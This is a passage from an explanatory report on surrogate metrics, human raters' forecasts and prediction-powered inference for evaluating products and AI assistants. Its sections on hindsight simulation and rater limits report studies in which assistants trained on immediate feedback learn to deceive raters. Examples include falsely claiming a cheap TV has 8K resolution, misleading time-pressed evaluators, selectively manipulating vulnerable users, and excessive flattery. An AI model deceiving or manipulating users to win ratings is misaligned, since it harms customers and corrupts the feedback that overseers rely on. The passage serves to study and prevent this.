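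The company can't narrow this range by analyzing the same data further. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in this setting, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. Adding signals can make surrogacy more plausible. In their example, a company uses data from informative advertisements to link clicks to purchases, then tests a clickbait advertisement. An index based on clicks alone would predict more sales. Adding time spent on the website would probably make the index less wrong, because people who click on clickbait tend to leave quickly.

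### A test with nine years of outcomes

To test the method, researchers need an experiment that ran long enough to measure the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues used GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people in Riverside to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

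Athey and colleagues tried to predict this result without using it. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places in California, ignoring who had received training there. The early signals were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which uses the average effect so far as the prediction for the nine-year average.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
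|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate was too high for years because the programme got people into work quickly and the control group later caught up. The index came close to the true effect with six quarters of data but was too low with three or fewer. With that little data, surrogacy also failed a direct check, because people's assigned group still helped predict their later employment after accounting for the early signals.

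The six-quarter estimate had a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year measurement. Predictions vary less than real outcomes because they leave out variation that the early signals don't explain. But this standard error is calculated assuming that surrogacy holds, so a wrong estimate can look precise. Researchers also couldn't have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, for reuse in later studies of similar programmes.

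### Two weeks against nine at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments with personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 test versions. For each version, they measured the effect on a daily metric averaged over 63 days, then tried to predict that effect from the first 14 days of the same metric. They called this an auto-surrogate because the early signal is the short-run version of the outcome.

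The 14-day prediction and the 63-day measurement agreed about 95% of the time on whether a result was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. But even a method that always answered "no significant effect" would have agreed about 80% of the time, because roughly four in five of the 63-day results were not significant.

The results for launches are more informative. If Netflix launched every version with a significantly positive effect on the 14-day index, 79% of those versions would also have a significantly positive effect at 63 days (the precision). These would make up 65% of the versions that Netflix would launch using the 63-day measurement (the recall). Zhang and colleagues call both figures recall in their abstract, but their results section gives the first as precision. So for every 100 versions that Netflix would launch using the 63-day measurement, it would launch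 65 using the index, miss 35, and add about 17 that didn't have a significantly positive effect at 63 days. None of the added versions had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the time saved is worth the missed launches. At 65% recall, Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to find as many improvements, but two-week experiments could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many experiments. Their argument assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones and take few resources to test.

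The test was also easier than predicting a separate, later outcome, such as the metric in the ninth week alone. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement is automatic.

### Choosing who gets a discount

A company can also use predicted outcomes to train a policy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) did this at *The Boston Globe* to choose which digital subscribers should get a discount to maximise revenue over three years. In August 2018 they ran an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, 806 of whom received a price of $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The early signals were six months of revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. They used records of earlier subscribers to predict three-year revenue from these signals, then trained a policy to maximise it.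 The policy offered the discount to 21% of subscribers, with a predicted gain of $40 per subscriber over three years (95% interval $10 to $75).

Three-year revenue was not yet available to check this prediction, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 18-month revenue. They trained one policy on 18-month revenue as predicted from the first six months and another on actual 18-month revenue. The policy trained on predictions would have earned $8 less per subscriber than the other, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. The difference in earnings could easily be zero, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of $20 per subscriber.

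Policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months were not detectably better than giving no discounts, although the short-run version of the goal had worked well at Netflix. A discount lowers revenue immediately, while its benefit comes later from subscribers who would otherwise have left. An index built on only one month of signals also did not beat giving no discounts, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and subscribers had not yet reacted to the return of the full price.

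Yang and colleagues also show that the index can be accurate enough to train a policy even if it is not accurate enough to estimate an effect. Choosing whether to offer a discount only requires the index to get the sign of the effect right for each type of subscriber. If it predicts a gain of $30 and the true gain is $10, the choice is still correct. An error loses money only if it changes the choice, which is most likely for subscribers whose true effect is near zero, where each wrong choice costs little.

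### When the early effect has the wrong sign

Sigerson and colleagues drew their findings from a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. Among other evidence, the paper cites Microsoft researchers who in 2012 could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

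The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The reversals that participants did know about were concentrated in a few areas: content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games. Sigerson and colleagues give these examples of changes to quality:

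| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook weakened the quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
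| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent above the control group's after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent on refining searches | Users returned less often |

In each case, worse content or more interruptions temporarily increased activity, and people took weeks or years to adjust their habits. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's language model or standing instructions. Most changes to a support assistant alter the quality of its answers, so a general finding that reversals are rare is less reassuring for these changes than for a change to a page layout.

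The evidence that reversals are rare also comes from a biased selection of experiments. Teams quickly stop experiments that look very bad and reserve the longest ones for their most important changes. Nobody knows how many of the stopped experiments would have recovered, as the YouTube one did.

Participants also agreed that the short-run version of the goal metric is often hard to beat as a predictor. They mostly judged a predictor by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run outcome, an easier standard than estimating the size of the effect correctly. They were sceptical of elaborate indices partly because managers want to know why a metric changed, which is hard to explain with a model that has dozens of inputs. The short-run metric works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, and for new products or radical changes.

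The main weakness of using a goal metric's short-run value as an early signal is that it often fails to detect an effect. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. The short-run version of the goal metric correlated best with the long-run effect, but it also showed a significant effect least often. In general, the more sensitive a metric was, the less closely it followed the goal. They blended several metrics and found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the goal metric and still moved in the same direction.

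### Learning from past experiments

When a surrogate index is fitted to historical data, differences between people, such as how much free time they have, can look like the effect of an early signal. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month Pandora experiment in which methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

A platform with many finished experiments can avoid this bias by fitting a line that predicts each experiment's long-run effect from its short-run effect, as medical researchers do across trials. Randomisation makes the groups in each experiment alike on average, so differences in free time no longer bias the line.

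Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found that a rule that predicts later outcomes from early outcomes can fail to predict later treatment effects from early ones. They compared results from the first 20 days with those on day 55 in 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationship were linear, the same rule should have worked for both outcomes and effects. The mismatch was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002).

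Their alternative is to find past experiments whose early effects followed a similar course to the new experiment's, then fit the line only to those. On later experiments, this method predicted more accurately than two others that forecast each arm's outcome and then subtract one forecast from the other. They could not compare it with a full surrogate index, which requires records of individual customers.

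The workshop participants agreed that surrogates learned from experiments are better than those learned from observational data, if a platform has enough experiments. Without further constraints on the model, the platform needs at least as many long experiments as there are signals in the index, and those experiments must resemble the new one. A model fitted to experiments on notifications may be very misleading for a change in ranking. Few platforms have enough such experiments, but even one long experiment is useful for checking an existing index.

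### How noise can make a useless proxy look good

Across many experiments, early and late effects can seem to rise and fall together even if the treatments did nothing. Suppose that, by chance, the treatment group in one experiment contains slightly more heavy users than the control group. Its clicks in the first week will be higher, and so will its activity six months later. In another experiment, the control group may have more heavy users, and both differences will be negative. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error.

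Analysts can see the problem by creating placebo experiments, in which they randomly relabel real users as treatment and control. The true effects are all zero, yet the estimated effects on clicks will still correlate with the estimated effects on later activity.

As in the medical method, let αᵢ be the true effect of experiment i on the proxy and βᵢ its true effect on the outcome. Analysts see only the estimates αᵢ + uᵢ and βᵢ + vᵢ, where u and v are the chance errors. A line fitted through the estimates has the slope

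slope = [Cov(α, β) + Cov(u, v)] / [Var(α) + Var(u)]

Suppose the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 1, the errors in the proxy have a variance of 4, and the errors in the proxy and the outcome have a covariance of 2. If the proxy is useless, its true slope is 0, but the fitted slope is (0 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.4. If the proxy is good and its true slope is 0.5, the fitted slope is (0.5 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.5. Analysts could barely tell the two proxies apart from their fitted slopes.

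Larger experiments help, but adding more experiments of the same size doesn't, because each has as much noise as the last. With four times as many users in each experiment, the errors' variance and covariance shrink to a quarter, and the useless proxy's slope falls to 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. But most changes to a product have tiny effects, so even very large experiments can contain more noise than effect. The same problem may have affected the comparison of 70 metrics at Google. The short-run and long-run versions of a metric come from the same users and are likely to share a lot of noise, which would raise their correlation. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that they struggle to separate correlation in noise from correlation in effects.

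Experiment splitting removes the shared noise. Analysts randomly divide the users in each experiment into two halves, each with its own treatment and control groups. They estimate the effect on the proxy in the first half and the effect on the outcome in the second. Both halves test the same treatment, so the true effects are the same in each. But the halves contain different people, so an excess of heavy users in one doesn't affect the estimate from the other.

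This takes Cov(u, v) out of the top of the formula, but the noise in the proxy, Var(u), remains at the bottom and pulls the slope towards zero. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, remove that as well by estimating the effect on the proxy in both halves:

slope = Σᵢ (proxy effect in half 1 × outcome effect in half 2) / Σᵢ (proxy effect in half 1 × proxy effect in half 2)

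With many experiments, the errors average out in both sums. This version of the formula assumes that effects are measured from a baseline of zero. In the example, the estimated slope approaches 0 for the useless proxy and 0.5 for the good one.

Splitting each experiment's users in half makes the estimates from each half noisier, so the method needs many experiments. It also can't detect a treatment that affects the outcome without changing any of the measured signals. Platforms have to keep either separate results for each half or individual user records. The DoorDash dataset contains only averages for whole treatment and control groups, so splitting its experiments would require the original records.

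## How accurately do human raters foresee outcomes?

A rating records what someone thinks, whereas the early signals that online platforms use mostly record what people did, such as clicking or coming back. If the outcome is still to come, the rater has to guess it. For example, a person who marks a support conversation as solved is predicting that the customer won't have the same problem next week. To find out how good such predictions are, researchers need cases with both a rating and a later result. Few organisations keep both, but a military academy in the United States and a chain of clinics in Kenya have.

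### Student evaluations and later courses

Universities ask students to rate their professors at the end of a course. These ratings are usually hard to check against later learning, because students choose their professors and can avoid a subject after a bad start. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by using records from the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and requires all students, including those who plan to major in the humanities, to take further courses in mathematics, physics and engineering.

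The records cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus because professors in that course had almost no way to favour their own students. Every class had the same syllabus and took the same exam, and the professors divided the marking by question, so one graded question 1 for everybody and another graded question 2. Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on students' marks in calculus and on the same students' marks in the later courses that build on it.

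Professors with better evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus (rank correlation 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). This was true even for the question about how much students had learned. On average, professors who scored one point higher on that question had an effect on calculus marks that was 0.59 standard deviations higher, relative to other professors, and an effect on later marks that was 0.47 standard deviations lower. The professor with the worst effect on later marks ranked sixth in the evaluations.

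The students had noticed a real benefit, but it didn't last. Professors saw the exam before they gave it and could spend class time on what it covered. Students who got this kind of coaching may well have felt that they were learning a lot. Students of professors with more than three years' experience got lower marks in calculus but higher marks later, possibly because these professors covered the subject more broadly. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the cause. Students may also have worked harder after a disappointing calculus mark, which would make their professor look better than he or she was.

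The effects are also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raises later marks by 5% of a standard deviation among students, so an extra point in the evaluations corresponds to a loss of roughly 2%. Professors' two effects have a rank correlation of −0.68, but that figure comes from estimates that the statistical model had already pulled towards the average. The model's direct estimate of the relationship is close to zero, and the true value could be positive or negative. It is fairly safe to conclude that good evaluations did not predict better results later, but less safe to conclude that they predicted worse ones.

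### Physicians' ratings of care in Nairobi

Physicians are experts on medical care, so they might judge it better than students judge teaching. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes both physicians' ratings and patients' own reports from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covers nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025.

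For the fast signal, 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. For the slow signal, Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% of the patients seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and about 60% of patients did not answer.

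The physicians' ratings and the patients' reports measure different things. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better with or without the tool. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better on their own, so even a perfect judge of treatment could not predict very well who will recover within eight days.

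The ratings were noisy as well. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed only a little more often than chance on whether the treatment contained an error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This noise largely averages out over thousands of visits. But the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, their median note was about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without the tool. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, which the physicians could judge only from what the clinician wrote down. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect more thorough notes rather than better care.

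Korom and colleagues also had AI models grade the visits. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, which would normally be a reason to use it as a cheap substitute. But its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 13%. A substitute rater can match people well on average and still favour one side of a comparison. As Korom and colleagues point out, AI Consult is itself a language model that reads the notes, so clinicians who revise their notes until it no longer flags a problem may also be raising the ratings another model would give them.

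The outcomes were also flawed. Patients who received medication that a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were satisfied when they got the medicine they had hoped for. They thought of this analysis only after seeing the data, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if this explanation is right, a company that trained a model to keep patients from going elsewhere would teach it to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, and the physician's immediate rating would be the better guide.

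A later trial had much more complete outcomes, losing track of only 90 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same tool on 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, again assigning it to clinicians at random. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. The panel also judged the quality of care in 2,000 visits, and the odds that it found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

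Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The physicians' ratings gave no reason to expect such a large benefit. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 85,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and more after accounting for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Given the results, the physicians may have correctly recognised a modest improvement in care, or they may have been impressed by better notes.

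### Scoring a single rater

Comparisons between groups reveal little about how well any one rater foresees outcomes. To measure that, a company can ask each rater for a probability and compare it with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − Y)²

Here p is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A rater who gives a conversation an 80% chance of staying solved scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 80%, a rater who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while one who says 100% can expect 0.20.

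In the running example, the raters gave only verdicts of solved or unsolved, which the company can read as probabilities of 100% and 0%. They were wrong about 520 of the 2,000 conversations with known outcomes (400 that they rated solved and 120 that they rated unsolved), so these probabilities have a Brier score of 0.260. Predicting the average, 66%, for every conversation without reading any transcripts would give a better (lower) score of 0.224.

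The raters do know something, however. Of the conversations they rated solved, 75% stayed solved, compared with 30% of those they rated unsolved. The Brier score can be split into three parts that separate what the raters know from how they express it:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

0.260 = 0.068 − 0.032 + 0.224

| Part | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
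| Calibration error | Gap between stated probabilities and observed rates | 0.8 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.30)² = 0.068 |
| Discrimination | How far each group's observed rate is from the average | 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.66)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.66)² = 0.032 |
| Uncertainty | How unpredictable the outcome is without any rating | 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 |

If the company reads "solved" as 75% and "unsolved" as 30%, the calibration error disappears and the score improves to 0.192. This kind of correction, which the next section develops, needs only a modest number of outcomes. No correction can add discrimination, because the raters would have to notice differences that they missed.

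A rater's discrimination can also reflect knowledge of problem types rather than of answer quality. Suppose password problems usually stay solved and billing disputes usually don't. A rater who has learned this will discriminate well across all conversations, even if they can't tell a good answer to a billing dispute from a bad one. Their ratings would help forecast next month's workload but wouldn't help train a reward model, which has to rank different answers to the same question. The company should therefore compare scores within each type of problem.

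### Giving better raters more weight

If some raters foresee outcomes better than others, counting them all equally seems wasteful. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their record, for problems such as nuclear plant safety, where direct data are scarce.

Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The organisers then score each expert on calibration and information. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by as much as this one did. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration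 score falls below a cut-off.

The product of the calibration and information scores depends mostly on calibration, because calibration scores vary far more. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.01 and 2. Their products are 0.5 and 0.02, so the first expert gets 96% of the weight even though the second gave much narrower ranges.

The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on the seed questions, whose answers are known. For each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and checked the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and the performance-weighted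 forecasts were less well calibrated on the held-out questions than the equally weighted ones.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen had found less support for performance weights in 2008. When he left out one seed question at a time in 14 earlier studies, performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for that question. The later results support Cooke, but his test rewards narrow ranges as well as accuracy, so someone who cares mainly about calibration might still prefer equal weights.

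The method is harder to apply to the support assistant. If 100 raters share the 2,000 conversations with known outcomes, each has only 20. For a rater who is wrong 26% of the time, the measured error rate would then have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the company could barely tell good raters from lucky ones. Weighting also wouldn't correct a mistake that all the raters made, such as trusting a confident tone.

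### When the output changes the forecast

Scores and weights based on past outcomes rely on raters staying about as accurate. In reward learning, raters base their forecasts on text that the policy produces, and training changes that text. Liang and colleagues argue that this gives the policy an incentive to make raters' forecasts worse.

When the consequences of an output lie in the future, the rating depends on what the rater expects to happen:

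expected rating = true expected outcome + error in the rater's forecast

A policy can raise its rating by increasing either term on the right. In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions have it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't listed. An assistant trained on immediate feedback tells the customer that the $1,010 television has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it. At the end of the conversation, the customer believes they saved $428 on the same feature, so they will probably give a higher rating than a customer who was told the truth. The reward model then correctly learns that people prefer such answers.

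The remedy is to ask for the rating after the rater has seen what happened. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad advice may harm them, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences with a language model. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It works like this:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to the assistants of two different shops.
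2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the consequence, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The evaluator sees the conversations and the consequences and picks the shop with the better service.
5. These choices train the assistant, either through a reward model or directly.

Ordinary training lacks step 3. The method works only if the simulated consequence of a purchase doesn't depend on what the assistant said about it. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. A lie can then affect which television the customer buys, but not what that television turns out to be like. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator is safe in this respect, because the assistant's words can't influence its mistakes.

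That argument applies to little besides flattery. A simulator's systematic errors become errors in the reward, just as raters' errors do. If the simulator wrongly models one brand as reliable, for example, the assistant will earn rewards by steering customers towards that brand, and it can do so without saying anything false.

### How far ahead the rater must see

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much hindsight is enough. They assume that later consequences count for less, by a factor γ for each step into the future. If the rater sees the first N steps after the conversation, the difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

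γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total value can't exceed 10. With N = 0, the error can be as large as 9. This maximum falls to 1.1 with 20 steps and to 0.05 with 50. But if γ is 0.99, which gives the future more weight, the total can reach 100, and the error after 20 steps can still be as large as 81. A week of hindsight may therefore be plenty for judging a purchase but almost no help in judging career advice. The formula also assumes that the consequences shown are the true ones.

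### Three kinds of advice

The experiments used three settings: a shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, only the assistant could see a table with the price and eight features of three options, so the customer had to ask about them. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, and produced 11,000 comparisons for each setting. The assistants were much smaller models from the same family.

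The researchers could use the true information in the table to calculate a "true utility" for each customer. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying one that did scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The $1,438 television would score 1 and the $1,860 one would score 0.77.

In the shop setting, training an assistant on immediate feedback with a reward model gave an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, meaning the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. When the assistant's own small model was the simulator, true utility was still 0.12. The other two settings showed the same pattern.

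Immediate feedback did less damage (−0.51) when the researchers trained the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons. One likely reason is that an assistant trained with a reward model keeps producing new answers and receiving scores for them, so it has more chances to find claims that customers overrate. Training on shop conversations also affected performance on unrelated tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up statements, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback and was 58% after training with hindsight.

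### Two hundred shoppers

The 200-person experiment mentioned at the start tested whether the same training would fool real people. Besides collecting the two ratings, Liang and colleagues calculated each participant's true utility and measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
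| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but found no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate feedback. The participants came from the same pool and did the same task, so the difference came from the assistant. A company could therefore find that its raters were accurate on an honest assistant, train on their ratings, and lose that accuracy without any change in the raters.

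The study has limits that matter for real products. Language models supplied both the training labels and the consequences. To check the labels, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model on all 10, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%, and a majority vote hides how much individuals disagreed. People took part only in the shop setting.

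The tasks were also unusually easy to check, because a table listed the relevant facts, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. For the support assistant, a simulator would have to predict whether a workaround will corrupt a customer's data a week later. If it could do that reliably, the company could just use it to test the workaround. Hindsight simulation helps most when the developers have the facts and only the rater lacks them.

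### Raters who are short of time

Earlier evidence came from tasks that required no forecast. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programming tasks.

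Those evaluators could in principle have found the mistakes by reading the whole passage or testing the program more thoroughly, but more time would not have helped the shoppers, who couldn't look inside the box. If raters miss errors that are visible in the output, a company can pay for more rating time or better tools, but if the evidence doesn't exist yet, it has to wait for the outcome or simulate it.

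Williams and colleagues (2024) later found, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that a model can also learn which users to mislead. They trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Such a change would barely affect the raters' average accuracy. Those users were simulated, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering after training based partly on real users' thumbs-up ratings.

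## How can a few measured outcomes correct many ratings?

Raters who err in a consistent direction are still useful, because a company can measure their error in a small sample and subtract it from the other ratings. Survey statisticians have long done this with the difference estimator, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its current name and extended it to predictions from any machine-learning model.

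### Average the predictions, then add the average error

The method needs a prediction f for every case. This can be the rating itself or a model's estimate of the chance of success. Outcomes are known for n cases, and another N cases have only predictions. The company then takes three steps:

1. Average the predictions over the N cases without outcomes.
2. In the outcome-labelled sample, subtract each prediction from its outcome and average the differences.
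3. Add the two averages.

A later version called PPI++ adds a weight λ, which sets how much the predictions count:

estimate = mean of Y (labelled) + λ × [mean of f (unlabelled) − mean of f (labelled)]

With λ = 1 this is the same as the three steps, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the predictions. If the company picked the labelled cases at random, the two means of f estimate the same number, so the bracket is zero on average, even if the predictions are far too high or unrelated to the outcome. For any fixed λ, bad predictions can add noise to the estimate but can't bias it.

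A term that averages zero helps by showing whether the labelled sample was typical. If the labelled conversations have lower predictions than the rest, they were probably harder than usual, so their success rate slightly underestimates the overall rate.

Take a later month of the support assistant, again with 100,000 conversations, of which a random 2,000 have a 30-day record. A model trained on earlier months reads each transcript and its rating, then predicts the chance that the problem stays solved. The predictions average 0.70 over the 98,000 conversations without outcomes. In the other 2,000 they average 0.69, but only 0.58 of the problems stayed solved. With λ = 1 the estimate is

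0.70 + (0.58 − 0.69) = 0.59

The predictions were 11 points too high, which the outcomes alone would have revealed. The predictions move the estimate by only one point, and their main benefit is precision. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance with the best choice of λ, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes:

variance = [Var(Y) / n] × [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

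Here Var(Y) is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, so outcomes alone give a standard error of √(0.244 / 2,000) = 0.011. If ρ is 0.6, the second factor is 0.65 and the standard error falls to 0.009. The company would need about 3,100 outcomes to match that without the ratings.

When predictions greatly outnumber outcomes, they reduce the number of outcomes needed by a fraction of roughly ρ², in this case 36%. Without predictions, the company would need about 8,700 outcomes for each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 66% to 68%. With predictions this good for 100,000 conversations per version, it would still need about 5,700.

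A correlation of 0.6 may also be hard to reach. In the first month's data, the raters' verdicts of solved or unsolved correlate with the outcomes at only 0.38, which would save about 14%. Using those verdicts at full weight would make the estimate slightly worse than ignoring them, with a standard error of 1.10 points instead of 1.06, because a verdict changes from 0 to 1 while the true success rate rises only from 30% to 75%. The best λ is 0.44, which shrinks the verdicts to about the right scale.

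In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on machine translation, with human scores as the slow signal. They hid most of the human scores in six datasets and tried to recover the average difference in quality between pairs of translation systems. When they used only GEMBA, a language-model judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with a few human scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

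Gao and colleagues also found that comparing systems on the same sentences was nearly always more precise than comparing them on different sentences. A support company can do the same for ratings but not for outcomes, because each customer receives only one reply.

### When there are too few outcomes

The company must estimate the best λ from the same scarce outcomes. The developers of PPI++ had written that it would "always improve" on using outcomes alone, but their proof was for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones. If the predictions and outcomes follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and predictions are available for unlimited cases, PPI++ beats outcomes alone only if

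|ρ| > 1 / √(n − 2)

With 27 outcomes, the correlation must exceed 1/√25 = 0.2. With 2,000, it must exceed only 0.02, so the company meets the requirement overall. It might not if it divided its 2,000 outcomes among 70 types of problem and estimated a separate λ for each, because each estimate would use only about 29 outcomes and the correlation would again have to exceed about 0.2.

Useless predictions do little harm, adding about 4% to the variance with 27 outcomes. A bigger concern is that the margin of error can be too narrow. The usual procedure picks the λ that gives the smallest estimated variance, then calculates the margin of error as if that λ had been known in advance. Mani and colleagues tried this on protein data with good predictions (a correlation of 0.81). With 20 outcomes, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

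Cross-fitting removes the small bias that comes from using the same outcomes twice. Analysts split the outcomes into two halves, estimate λ in each half, apply it to the other half, and average the two results. But each λ is estimated from half as many outcomes, so a correlation of 0.2 is enough only with more than 54 outcomes in total.

If the company trains its prediction model on the 2,000 outcomes and then uses the same outcomes to measure the model's error, the error will look too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their test on housing prices it produced intervals that were too narrow.

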